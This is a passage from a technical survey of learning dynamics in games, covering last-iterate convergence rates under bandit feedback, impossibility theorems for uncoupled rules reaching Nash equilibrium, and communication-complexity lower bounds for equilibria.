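Fiegel and colleagues' second algorithm needs no seed. Each player pulls its policy slightly towards the uniform one before every round, plays, and then makes an EXP3 update. As with an entropy bonus of size $\tau$, this shifts the equilibrium and leaves a gap of order $\tau$. The players' distance from the shifted equilibrium is of order $1/(\tau\sqrt t)$. The players set $\tau$ in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ to make the two errors equal in the final round $T$, which gives a gap of order $T^{-1/4}$.

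When each player has two actions, the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square gap of 0.01 after about $2.5\times10^{11}$ rounds. The bound for the seeded algorithm requires about $7\times10^{22}$ rounds, largely because its constants are loose.

However, the players must know $T$ in advance. If they plan for $10^8$ rounds, the guaranteed gap after $10^6$ rounds is about 0.1, whereas an algorithm with a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ in every round would reach 0.03. If play continues past round $T$, the error of order $\tau$ remains.

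Fiegel and colleagues tried to let $\tau$ shrink during play but could not prove convergence. The shifted equilibrium moves as $\tau$ falls, and it may approach the true equilibrium too slowly in games where the true equilibrium leaves some actions unused.

Another common solution, restarting with twice the horizon whenever time runs out, would again require a shared seed. Each new learner starts from the uniform policy, which may be far from equilibrium, so the players would have to keep using the old learner and switch to the new one gradually. They would need the seed to choose the same learner in each round. Fiegel and colleagues left open whether players can have a guarantee for every round without any such synchronisation.

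### Playing the average

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, also from 2025, gives a way to do this without a seed. Each player runs a background learner but always plays the average of the policies the learner has proposed so far. But the learner needs feedback on how its actions would do against the latest policy proposed by the opponent's learner, and the opponent never plays that policy.

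With full payoff vectors, a player can work this out exactly. Let $\bar u_t$ be the payoffs it sees in round $t$, when the opponent plays its average policy. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, so $\bar u_t$ is the average of the payoffs against all the proposals, and the payoffs against the latest one are

$$u_t=t\,\bar u_t-(t-1)\,\bar u_{t-1}.$$

In the earlier matching pennies example, the mismatcher's probabilities of heads in the first three rounds were 0.500, 0.450 and 0.401. If it plays the running averages instead, it uses 0.475 in round 2 and 0.450 in round 3, and heads earns the matcher $-0.050$ and $-0.099$. The formula gives $3\times(-0.099)-2\times(-0.050)\approx-0.198$, which is what heads would earn against 0.401. The background learners therefore receive the same payoffs as before and spiral outwards in the same way, but the players play the averages, which in round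 14 are 0.496 and 0.546, with a gap of only 0.10.

Using optimistic multiplicative weights as the background learner gives a gap of order $(\log d)/t$ in every round. The players need no seed, messages or horizon, but both must use the method and start at the same time. If the opponent started earlier, the formula returns a blend of its latest proposal and its average, although this error fades as play continues. The lower bound doesn't apply here because full payoff vectors have no noise, so a player can recover even tiny differences between its actions.

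Under bandit feedback the players have to estimate $\bar u_t$, and the formula multiplies the estimation error by $t$. The players therefore hold their policies fixed for an epoch of about $d\,t^4$ rounds before computing the next average. They also choose a random action with probability $1/t$. A rare action then gets about $t^3$ samples, so its estimate has an error of $t^{-3/2}$, which the formula turns into $t^{-1/2}$. The proof sums the squares of these errors, which are of order $1/t$, so the total grows only logarithmically. After $n$ epochs the gap is about $1/n$ and the players have used about $n^5$ rounds, so the rate is $t^{-1/5}$ when $t$ counts rounds instead of epochs.

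The guarantee holds with high probability in every round, and the seeded algorithm offers no such guarantee. But it relies on an agreed schedule. The epoch lengths depend on a confidence level and on the larger of the two players' action counts, so both players need to know these values. The algorithm meets the paper's definition of uncoupled learning, but the players aren't fully independent.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reduction for a wider class of games. The two players choose points $x$ and $y$ from convex sets, and one wins $x^\top Ay$ from the other. A matrix game is the special case in which the points are probability distributions.

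However, each player's feedback is the exact value of $x^\top Ay$, not the payoff of one sampled pair of actions. In matching pennies, a matcher with $p=0.6$ facing $q=0.45$ would observe its expected payoff of $-0.02$, not a win or loss of 1. Maiti and colleagues therefore call results for the two kinds of feedback "not directly comparable".

A player that observes exact values can test a policy by moving only slightly towards it. In half of the rounds of phase $t$, the player uses its average policy. In the other half, it moves a fraction $t^{-2}$ of the way towards a random test point. The difference between the two payoffs, divided by $t^{-2}$, shows what the test point would earn compared with the average policy. In phase 100 the shift is one part in 10,000, so the noise in sampled payoffs would hide its effect. The opponent's experiments also add noise, but its shifts are just as small,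 so every comparison is useful. A phase then needs about $t^3$ rounds instead of $t^4$. With $t$ now counting rounds, the rate is $t^{-1/4}$, with high probability in every round. The players don't need a shared seed, but they must use the same phases. Unlike the epochs above, the phases don't depend on the size of either player's action set.

### Convergence in every round without a seed

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, April 2026) answered the open question. If both players run its algorithm, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ in every round $t$ with high probability, up to a logarithmic factor. The players see only their own actions and payoffs, and they need no seed, epochs or horizon. In round $t$, each player updates its policy with a step size proportional to $t^{-3/4}$ and a log-barrier bonus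 proportional to $t^{-1/4}$, again up to a logarithmic factor.

The log barrier keeps rare events from disrupting learning. If a player takes an action with probability 0.001 and loses 1, its estimate of the action's loss is 1,000. The proof involves the square of this estimate multiplied by a weight that depends on the bonus. With entropy, the weight is the action's probability, which gives $1{,}000^2\times0.001=1{,}000$. This is harmless on average because it happens only once in a thousand rounds, but it makes high-probability guarantees difficult. With the log barrier, the weight is the probability squared, so the result is 1 however rare the action is.

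A different proof technique allows the bonus to shrink during play. The 2025 proof tracked the distance to the shifted equilibrium, which can move a lot as $\tau$ falls. The new proof tracks how far the current policies are from satisfying the conditions for that equilibrium, and these conditions change only slightly when $\tau$ does. If $U_t$ is the square of this error, one round gives roughly

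$$U_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)U_t+t^{-3/2}+\text{noise}.$$

The bonus shrinks $U_t$ by a fraction $1/t$, and the step size contributes the $t^{-3/2}$ term. The two balance when $U_t$ is of order $t^{-1/2}$, so the error is of order $t^{-1/4}$. Fiegel and colleagues don't calculate the constants in their bound. They expect the constants to be high in theory but conjecture that they are reasonable in practice.

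The table compares the methods for matrix games and bilinear problems. The last column again uses only the exponents.

| Method | What a player sees besides its own action | What the players share | Guarantee | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiegel and colleagues, explore or exploit | Sampled payoff | Seed | Root mean square, every round | $10^8$ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, regularised | Sampled payoff | Known horizon | Root mean square, final round | $10^8$ |
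| *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, bandit version | Sampled payoff | Epochs | High probability, every round | $10^{10}$ |
| Maiti and colleagues | Exact value of both policies | Phases | High probability, every round | $10^8$ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, log barrier | Sampled payoff | Common parameters | High probability, every round | $10^8$ |
| Hait and colleagues | Sampled payoff and opponent's move | Epochs | High probability, every round | $10^4$ |
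| Zhang | Sampled payoff and opponent's move | Common program | High probability, every round | $10^4$ |

Players who cannot see each other's moves therefore do not need the seed or the epochs to reach the best rate. Seeing the opponent's moves still makes a large difference, and no algorithm can remove that difference if the lower bound also holds for players who remember their own moves.

The log-barrier method also works in extensive-form games such as poker, in which players make several moves in turn with incomplete information. The rate is the same, but each update has to change the player's policy throughout the game tree. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether updating only the positions a player reached would be enough.

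## General games: why no simple uncoupled rule always reaches Nash equilibrium

Most of the guarantees so far are for zero-sum games, where a player can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own. In general games it can't, and Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that without this knowledge, no rule in a large class of learning rules always reaches Nash equilibrium, even if the players see each other's exact policies and have unlimited computing power.

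### The 2003 theorem

The theorem covers rules of the form

$$\dot x^i=F^i(x;\,u^i).$$

Here $x$ lists the current mixed strategies of all players, $u^i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function, and $\dot x^i$ is the direction and speed at which player $i$ changes its strategy. Play therefore runs in continuous time and without randomness. The players react only to current strategies, so they have no memory, and they are uncoupled because the other players' payoff functions don't appear in $F^i$. Hart and Mas-Colell also assume that $F$ is smooth and that small deviations from equilibrium shrink exponentially under the rule.

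No uncoupled rule works for all games with a single equilibrium $\bar x$, even though these should be the easiest case. Players who knew all the payoffs could compute $\bar x$ and follow $\dot x=\bar x-x$, which leads straight to it.

The proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if its coin differs from player 2's, player 2 if its coin differs from player 3's, and player 3 if its coin differs from player 1's. In the only equilibrium, all three flip fair coins. If player 3 wins $a$ instead of 1 when it shows heads and player 1 shows tails, then player 3 is willing to randomize only if player 1 shows heads with probability $a/(1+a)$. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not on its own.

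1. Let $a=1.083$. In the new equilibrium, player 1 shows heads 52% of the time and the others flip fair coins. A convergent rule must stay at equilibrium, so player 1 doesn't move when the strategies are $(0.52,\,0.5,\,0.5)$.
2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as in Jordan's game. If it sees the same strategies there, it must do the same thing, so it doesn't move in Jordan's game either, although 0.52 is the wrong strategy.
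3. The same argument works for any probability close to one half. As long as the others flip fair coins, nothing pulls player 1 back towards 0.5, which means that $\partial F^1/\partial x^1=0$ at the equilibrium. The same holds for players 2 and 3.
4. These three derivatives form the diagonal of the Jacobian matrix, which describes how small deviations evolve. Deviations die out only if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they can't all be negative.

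The players can still react to each other. Suppose each one moves away from the next player's lean with strength $k$ to improve its payoff. The eigenvalues are then $-k$ and $\tfrac k2(1\pm i\sqrt3)$, so small deviations spiral outwards and grow about 38-fold with each full rotation.

Player 1 lacks only the number $a$, and if it knew $a$, it could find its equilibrium strategy with one division. More computing power doesn't help, because the theorem already allows $F$ to be any smooth function, however hard to compute. Knowing $a$ approximately doesn't help either, because the theorem holds for any family that contains all games within some small distance of Jordan's. Two players are enough for a counterexample if they have a continuum of strategies. In Hart and Mas-Colell's example, each player picks a point in a disc and, near the centre, wants to be twice as far from the centre as the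 other.

Earlier work had found similar failures, but only for players who adjust in some payoff-improving way. Hart and Mas-Colell don't assume this, so short-sightedness can't explain the failures. They also point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, whose definition already involves coordination. Half in jest, they propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning.

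### Searching at random

The theorem doesn't cover players who randomise. They could try strategies at random until they reach an equilibrium and then stop, but no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether its own action is a best response.

In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) studied what such players need to reach equilibrium when play proceeds in rounds. All players see everyone's actions, each knows only its own payoff function, and their rules don't depend on the round number. The first goal is to reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, whenever one exists.

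Randomness alone does not guarantee that play reaches equilibrium. One of their examples amounts to matching pennies with a third option, to pass. The winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A player who passes alone loses, but if both pass, both get 1, and this is the only pure equilibrium. Suppose the players remember only the last round, and the matcher has just won. The matcher doesn't know the mismatcher's payoffs, which could make the current pair of actions the game's only pure equilibrium. In that case, the matcher would have to repeat its action for play to stay there. The same reasoning applies when the mismatcher wins, so a winner must always repeat its action. Unless both players pass, exactly one of them wins, so only the loser can change. If the loser passes, the other player still wins and repeats its action, so the two never both pass.

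Remembering two rounds solves the problem. Each player follows this rule:

- If all players did the same thing in the last two rounds, and the player's own action was a best response, it repeats that action.
- Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random.

A run might go like this:

| Round | Matcher | Mismatcher | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Both pick at random |
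| 2 | Heads | Tails | The pair has repeated; the mismatcher is winning and stays, the matcher picks at random |
| 3 | Pass | Tails | The pair has changed, so both pick at random |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | The pair has changed, so both pick at random |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | The pair has repeated and both are content, so they pass forever |

The search succeeds because the equilibrium is the only repeated pair at which nobody picks at random, and the players always have some chance of reaching it within three rounds. It is slow because that chance is small. In round 4 they have already found the equilibrium, but neither knows it, so both draw again and have to draw it a second time. The chance of drawing it twice in a row is 1 in 81, and the search takes 103 rounds on average. With $n$ players, $k$ actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the chance is $k^{-2n}$. With two actions each, the search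 takes about a million rounds for ten players and a trillion for twenty.

Having the players avoid actions that look bad, in order to speed this up, can prevent convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell note that even banning only the currently worst action would do so in some games. In Jordan's game, each player has only two actions, so the ban would leave only best responses, which don't lead to the equilibrium.

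The players all see each other's actions, and they use a repeated pair as a common signal to run their private tests in the same round. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the testing as "done individually, but in a coordinated manner".

### Mixed equilibria need a notebook

Many games have only mixed equilibria. For these, Hart and Mas-Colell replace the single action with a block of $K$ rounds and treat the frequencies of actions in the block as a mixed strategy. If the last $2K$ rounds consist of the same block twice, and a player's frequencies are nearly a best response to the others', the player repeats its actions from the block. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. With probability 1, the long-run frequencies converge to those of an approximate equilibrium.

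The players must choose $K$ before they know what kind of opponent they face, so $K$ must be large enough for every game with payoffs in the given range. With two players, two actions each and payoffs between $-1$ and 1, 80 rounds are enough to ensure that neither player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating. If the players pick actions at random, the probability that they repeat a given block of 80 rounds is about 1 in $10^{48}$.

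Even then, only the frequencies converge. The players follow a fixed cycle, so their play is predictable. Adding random delays makes their actions look independent in the long run. But no rule that uses only the last $R$ rounds, for any fixed $R$, can make the current policies themselves converge to approximate equilibria in every game. In matching pennies, players close to equilibrium will sooner or later both show heads $R$ times in a row by chance. The matcher then can't tell whether it is playing matching pennies, where it should keep flipping a coin, or a game in which the other player prefers heads, where it should show heads nearly every time.

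A player can avoid this problem if it has a finite memory and chooses what to keep in it. Once it has found a block of play that passes every player's test, it records the frequencies, plays them as a mixed strategy from then on and ignores whatever happens later. The policies then converge with probability 1 to an approximate equilibrium. The memory needs to hold only $2K+1$ rounds of play, one more than the cycling players remember.

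### Searching with nothing but one's own payoffs

Foster and Young dropped the requirement that players see each other's actions. In their method for two-player games, called regret testing, a player keeps the same mixed strategy for a "day" of $s$ rounds. In a small fraction of those rounds, it ignores the strategy and plays a random action. When the day ends, the player compares what each action earned on average in these trials with what the strategy earned on average in the other rounds. If some action did better by more than a tolerance $\tau$, the player draws a new strategy at random from a fine grid. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

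Suppose two players play matching pennies, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and $\tau=0.05$. The matcher shows heads 80% of the time and the mismatcher 30%. The matcher wins 38% of ordinary rounds but finds in its trials that tails would win 70%, so it draws a new strategy. The mismatcher wins 62% but could win 80% with tails, so it draws again too. If they then draw 52% and 49% heads, neither could gain more than 0.02 by switching to a single action. That is below $\tau$, so both usually keep their strategies.

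A string of unlucky trials can still make a player leave an equilibrium. Foster and Young prove that longer days make this exponentially rarer, so the players spend far more time near equilibrium than searching for it. Foster and Young must also rule out the possibility that the players keep taking turns being dissatisfied and never reach equilibrium together. They show that the dissatisfied player can happen to choose a strategy that makes the other dissatisfied too, after which both may draw equilibrium strategies on the same night.

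With suitable settings, at any late enough time the players are within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This is weaker than convergence, because the players keep moving away from equilibrium and coming back. The settings for which the proof guarantees this result are also extreme. For matching pennies with $\epsilon=0.1$, the proof's formulas give a grid of about 54,000 strategies per player and days of about $7\times10^{17}$ rounds each, and the search takes many such days.

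Players using regret testing can get closer to equilibrium over time by tightening the settings in stages. Their behaviour then converges in probability to the set of equilibria in every two-player game. But the stages change at random moments, and all players share the same stage number, so they need something like a shared seed in addition to the common days that regret testing already requires.

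Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (2004), extended the method to any number of players and strengthened the guarantee. Even a satisfied player occasionally draws a new strategy, and the settings tighten on a fixed timetable instead of at random. After each change of settings, a satisfied player searches only near its latest strategy, which preserves the players' progress. In almost every game, the players' current strategies converge with probability 1 to a single Nash equilibrium. In the remaining games, they can reach an approximate equilibrium if each player first adds a little random noise to its own payoff function. The basic method uses the other players' actions to compute regrets, but a variant estimates them from a player's own payoffs.

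Germano and Lugosi acknowledge that "a certain amount of coordination is required", since the players must use the same settings and start and end their periods together. By the definition used here, the players are payoff-based but not fully independent. The time to come within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium with high probability is bounded by a power of $1/\epsilon$ whose exponent grows at least in proportion to the total number of actions. If the exponent equaled that number, the bound for ten players with two actions each would be $10^{20}$ rounds at $\epsilon=0.1$. Bounds on the number of bits that players must exchange show that no uncoupled rule can be fast in every large game.

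Babichenko showed that if players see only their own actions and payoffs, no rule can make play settle on a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all games that have one, however long they search. If these players also have finite memory, they can't even ensure that the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium approaches 1. The two-round rule does make play settle on a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all such games, but it requires players to see the others' actions.

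Neither negative result holds if an approximate equilibrium is good enough. Hart and Mas-Colell had suggested a likely reason in 2006. Players who can't see each other have to keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium, in case something has changed. A player who experiments in one round in a hundred never settles on a single action, but its policy is still nearly a best response.

### Obstacles that remain when players know everything

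In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that doesn't assume uncoupledness. The players may know each other's payoffs and move in any way, provided their joint movement is continuous, deterministic and memoryless. The final version appeared in 2023 as *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*.

The obstacle is the shape of the set of equilibria. In one two-player game with three actions each, the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. Suppose some rule drew all strategies steadily towards this loop, and picture a rubber band lying along it. The space of all strategies has no holes, so the band can shrink to a point within it. After enough time, the rule would carry every stage of this shrinking into a thin tube around the loop. But a band that runs all the way round the tube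 can't shrink to a point inside it, so no such rule exists.

Jordan's game does not have this obstacle, because it has a single equilibrium and fully informed players can move directly to it. But in the game with the loop, telling the players each other's payoffs would not help.

The theorem excludes only a strict kind of convergence, in which a measure of progress must fall until play reaches the loop and be equal at all points on it. Milionis and colleagues summarize it more broadly, writing that any dynamics must have starting points that don't end up at a Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that players can always pick one equilibrium and head straight for it from wherever they are. This rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point in every game, including the one with the loop. It fails the stricter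 condition because players may start right next to another equilibrium and move away from it.

The loop also depends on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues show that in games without such ties, which are almost all games, heading for one equilibrium meets even the strict standard. But a rule that must converge, in the strict sense, to the whole set of $\epsilon$-equilibria fails in a set of games with positive volume, because the set of $\epsilon$-equilibria can still have a hole. They estimate numerically that the largest $\epsilon$ for which this happens is about 0.09 when payoffs are between 0 and 1.

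To head for an equilibrium, a rule must first find one, and no known algorithm does this efficiently in every game. Finding an equilibrium is complete for the class PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is the real obstacle, and that if some rule always converged and each of its steps were quick to compute, every problem in PPAD could be solved efficiently. The conjecture allows the rule to take exponentially many steps, so it isn't obvious that such a rule would help compute an equilibrium efficiently.

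The paper proves the conjecture for the rule that moves straight toward one equilibrium. A single step of this rule reveals a line containing the equilibrium, and the paper shows how to find an equilibrium on a given line quickly. It also proves that if a rule had both quickly computable steps and a quickly computable measure of progress, PPAD would equal CLS, a class it contains. Most researchers consider that unlikely. The general conjecture is open and may stay open for some time, because proofs of this kind usually treat the rule as a black box and query it at a few points. Unless PPAD problems are easy, there are convergent rules for which no such series of queries gives useful information about where the equilibrium is.

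All these impossibility results also apply to Markov games, which include matrix games as a special case. The search methods become much slower as the number of states grows, because the players have to search over whole policies. With ten states and two actions, each player has 1,024 deterministic policies, so two players have about a million possible pairs. Hitting the right pair twice in a row would take about $10^{12}$ attempts, and each attempt would have to last long enough for the players to judge their policies. Arslan and Yüksel's players avoid this blind search by moving towards best responses, but their guarantee holds only in weakly acyclic games.

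## General games: how many bits an equilibrium costs

Random search is slow, and the 2003 impossibility theorem leaves open whether a different uncoupled rule could be much faster. The answer depends on how much the players have to tell each other, because each starts with only its own payoff table and an equilibrium depends on all the tables. The communication complexity of an equilibrium is the number of bits that players must exchange, in the worst game of a given class, before each knows its part of an equilibrium.

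This way of counting lets the players agree on any protocol beforehand and compute for as long as they like, and it assumes they report honestly even when lying would benefit them. For randomised protocols, *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)* (Babichenko, 2019) also gives them an infinite string of shared coin flips. A lower bound under these conditions therefore also holds for players who share a seed or agree on a schedule. It needs no unproved assumption, whereas Biggar and colleagues' barriers hold only if certain complexity classes differ.

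### From bits to rounds

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication complexity as a lower bound for learning in games*, pointed out that such a bound also limits learning time. Uncoupled learners send no messages, but they see each other's actions, and a choice among $m$ actions carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits. With $n$ players, $T$ rounds carry at most $Tn\log_2 m$ bits. If an equilibrium costs $C$ bits, then

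$$T\ge\frac{C}{n\log_2 m}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the learning rule, so the bound applies to all uncoupled rules. Players who see less can't do better. For example, a payoff-based learner sees its own rewards instead of the others' actions, but a player who sees those actions and knows its own payoff table can work out the same rewards.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, note that players can send the bits of any protocol through their actions, for example by playing heads for 1 and tails for 0, so $C$ rounds are always enough. To do this, they may have to choose some actions with very low payoffs.

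The formula doesn't cover players who see each other's exact probabilities, as they do in the 2003 theorem. A probability can have infinitely many digits, and a player could encode its whole payoff table in them.

### Hiding a pure equilibrium

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that two players with $N$ actions each must exchange on the order of $N^2$ bits to decide whether their game has a pure equilibrium, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. That many bits are also enough, because each player can send one bit per entry of the payoff table to say whether it would keep its action there.

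Matching pennies shows why the players can't use far fewer bits. Neither this game nor its mirror image, in which the players swap roles, has a pure equilibrium. Suppose the players exchanged the same messages in both games. Now suppose player 1 has its payoffs from the first game and player 2 has its payoffs from the second, so both want to match. Each player has the same payoffs as in one of the original games, so both send the same messages again and conclude that there is no pure equilibrium, although this game has two. The players therefore need different messages for the two original games.

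With $N$ actions, there are $2^{N^2}$ ways to choose a winner for each entry of the table. Almost all of them give a game with no pure equilibrium, and any two of these games cause the same problem when mixed. Telling them apart therefore takes about $N^2$ bits. For 100 actions, that is about 10,000 bits, or at least 750 rounds.

Hart and Mansour turned to games with many players and two actions each. Their proof starts from a standard problem called set disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold a list of items from the same catalogue and want to know whether any item is on both lists. In the worst case, a deterministic protocol needs as many bits as the catalogue has items. Hart and Mansour build a game that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the lists overlap:

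1. The catalogue consists of the $2^n$ joint actions of $n$ players. Alice acts for half of the players and Bob for the other half.
2. If the joint action is on Alice's list, each of her players earns 2.
3. If it isn't, two of her players play matching pennies against each other, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and her other players earn 0. Bob's players follow the same rules with his list.
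4. A joint action on both lists is an equilibrium, because everyone earns the maximum. If it is missing from one list, the loser of that side's pennies game can earn at least 1 by turning its coin over, so it isn't an equilibrium.

In a four-player example, Alice has the first two players and Bob has the other two. Alice's list is HHHH and HTHT, and Bob's is HTHT and TTTT. At HHHH, Alice's players have no reason to switch, but one of Bob's players loses at matching pennies and would gain by switching. HTHT is the only equilibrium because it is the only entry on both lists. Without it on Bob's list, the game would have no equilibrium.

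Alice and Bob can each compute their own players' payoffs from their own list. Any procedure that finds pure equilibria would therefore let them compare the lists, so it must use at least $2^n$ bits.

With 30 players, each payoff table has $2^{30}$ entries, about 1.07 billion. The players need at least that many bits and transmit at most 30 per round, so they need at least 36 million rounds, or more than a year at one round per second. In a brute-force search, the players go through all joint actions, and each shows heads whenever it would be content to stay. This takes 1.07 billion rounds, so in the worst case no uncoupled rule can be more than 30 times faster than brute force. The two-round rule of Hart and Mas-Colell is much slower, taking about $10^{18}$ rounds.

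With a direct connection, 30 players could share one bit per table entry in seconds over an ordinary network, since that comes to about 134 megabytes per player. But the amount doubles with each additional player, and for 60 players it is about 144 petabytes each.

Hart and Mansour also consider random games, in which a fair coin flip determines which action is better for a player against each combination of the others' actions. The expected number of bits still grows in proportion to $2^n$, so a game need not be contrived to be this hard.

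### Exact mixed equilibria

Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so we can't encode the lists in whether one exists. For exact mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour use an $n$-player relative of Jordan's game. The players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads or tails. Player 2 earns 1 for differing from player 1, and everyone else earns 1 for matching the previous player. When players 1 and 2 both choose heads, player 2 also gets a bonus whose size depends on the choices of all the other players.

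In the only equilibrium, everyone except player 1 flips a fair coin. Player 1 shows heads with probability $1/(2-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average bonus over all combinations of the others' coins. With four players there are four combinations. Suppose each combination's bonus is either zero or a fixed value, and the four fixed values are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac17$. If only the first and third bonuses are nonzero, $\mu=0.175$ and player 1 shows heads 54.8% of the time. If all four are nonzero, player 1 shows heads 58.6% of the time. Since the denominators are different primes, the 16 possible patterns of bonuses give 16 different probabilities. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in every pattern, so telling player 1 which probability to use takes four bits.

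In general there are $2^{n-2}$ bonuses, and the players need one bit for each. For 30 players that is 268 million bits, or 9 million rounds.

This argument depends heavily on the equilibrium being exact. Player 2 could round $\mu$ to two decimal places and send it in seven bits. Player 1 would then be slightly off, but nobody could gain more than 0.01 by deviating. Hart and Mansour acknowledge that their techniques don't seem able to handle approximate equilibria.

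### Approximate equilibria at the end of a path

Approximate equilibria always exist and have short descriptions. In a two-player game, each player needs to mix over only about $\log N$ actions, and the players can check a proposed pair of strategies with one bit each. If the players need to communicate a lot, it must be to find the equilibrium.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that for some small constant $\epsilon$, finding an $\epsilon$-equilibrium requires communicating at least $N^{\epsilon}$ bits with two players and $N$ actions each, and at least $2^{\epsilon n}$ bits with $n$ players and two actions each. Both bounds hold even for randomised protocols. The second also holds if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the players may play any strategy.

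The proof places the equilibrium at the end of a long path through a network. To find the next point on the path, Alice and Bob must combine their private data about the current one, and they cannot skip ahead without a lot of communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein turn the path into a continuous function $f$ that leaves a point almost unmoved only near the path's end, then build a game around $f$. Alice's player earns more the closer its point $x$ is to the other player's point $y$, and Bob's player earns more the closer $y$ is to $f(x)$. Both players are satisfied only where $x$, $y$ and $f(x)$ nearly coincide, which is near the end of the path.

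However, neither side knows $f$, and each player's payoffs can depend only on that player's own data. The players therefore also announce their data about the current point as part of their actions, and extra payoffs reward them for announcing it correctly.

In *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Göös and Rubinstein (2018) raised the two-player lower bound to $N^{2-o(1)}$ bits, where $o(1)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. That is close to the number of bits needed to send a whole payoff table. Much of the improvement came from shorter announcements. Each additional bit in an announcement doubles the number of actions in the game, and they found a network in which a constant number of bits per point is enough, instead of about $\log N$.

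| Result | Players and actions | Equilibrium | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer and Sandholm | 2 players, $N$ actions | Pure (does one exist?) | Order of $N^2$ |
| Hart and Mansour | $n$ players, 2 actions | Pure (find one or rule it out) | $2^n$ |
| Hart and Mansour | $n$ players, 2 actions | Exact, possibly mixed | $2^{n-2}$ |
| Babichenko and Rubinstein | 2 players, $N$ actions | $\epsilon$-approximate | $N^{\epsilon}$ |
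| Babichenko and Rubinstein | $n$ players, 2 actions | $\epsilon$-approximate | $2^{\epsilon n}$ |
| Göös and Rubinstein | 2 players, $N$ actions | $\epsilon$-approximate | $N^{2-o(1)}$ |

The bounds for approximate equilibria describe how communication grows as games get larger, and they give almost no information about a game of ordinary size. According to Babichenko, the proofs work for an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-6}$ or, in many cases, much less. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and $n=30$ players, $2^{\epsilon n}$ is barely more than one bit. It reaches $2^{30}$ bits only with 30 million players.

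Players can reach an approximate equilibrium with very few bits if larger errors are allowed. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Alice names the pair of actions $(a,b)$ that she likes best and plays $a$, while Bob plays $b$ half of the time and his best response to $a$ the other half. Neither can gain more than $\tfrac12$ by deviating, and with 1,024 actions each the message takes 20 bits. Better protocols reduce the error to about 0.38 with a number of bits polynomial in $\log N$. Nobody knows how far below 0.38 the error can go, before reaching the tiny values in the proofs, without requiring many more bits, so it is unknown whether a practical target such as 0.01 requires them.

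### Why correlated equilibria need fewer bits

The size of the payoff tables, which are enormous for 30 players, does not by itself explain why a Nash equilibrium takes so many bits to find. Hart and Mansour show this with correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint actions that no player wants to depart from when each learns its part from a common signal. The tables are just as large, but the players can find an exact correlated equilibrium with a number of bits that grows only polynomially in $n$ and in the length of the payoffs. All of them run the same algorithm, which proposes a mixed strategy for everyone at each step, and each player announces the payoff it would expect before the algorithm continues.

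No-regret play reaches approximate equilibria without any announcements. A player can compute its regret from its own payoff table and the actions it has seen, so it doesn't need to know why the others acted as they did. Once everyone's regret is small, the record of joint actions is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which means no player would gain much by switching to a single fixed action. If each player has two actions, the record is also an approximate correlated equilibrium. For 30 such players with payoffs between 0 and 1, standard bounds for multiplicative weights show that 2,700 rounds are enough for an error of 0.1 with 99% probability. Over those rounds, the players' actions carry about 81,000 bits.

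In a Nash equilibrium the players must randomise independently, and each player's probabilities have to suit the others' payoffs, as player 1's had to suit player 2's bonuses. In a correlated equilibrium the players' actions can depend on each other, and the shared history of play creates this dependence. Hart and Mansour mention a corresponding mathematical difference: a correlated equilibrium solves a finite list of linear inequalities, while a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function.

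When two players have many actions, correlated equilibria are harder to reach than coarse correlated equilibria. To bring average regret down to about $\epsilon$ against $K$ alternatives, a player needs about $\ln K/\epsilon^2$ rounds. If each player has $N$ actions, the coarse version has $N$ alternatives, one for each fixed action. The full version has $N^N$, because a player may choose a different replacement for each action the signal could recommend. With $N=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the coarse version takes about 700 rounds and the full version about 700,000, ignoring constants.

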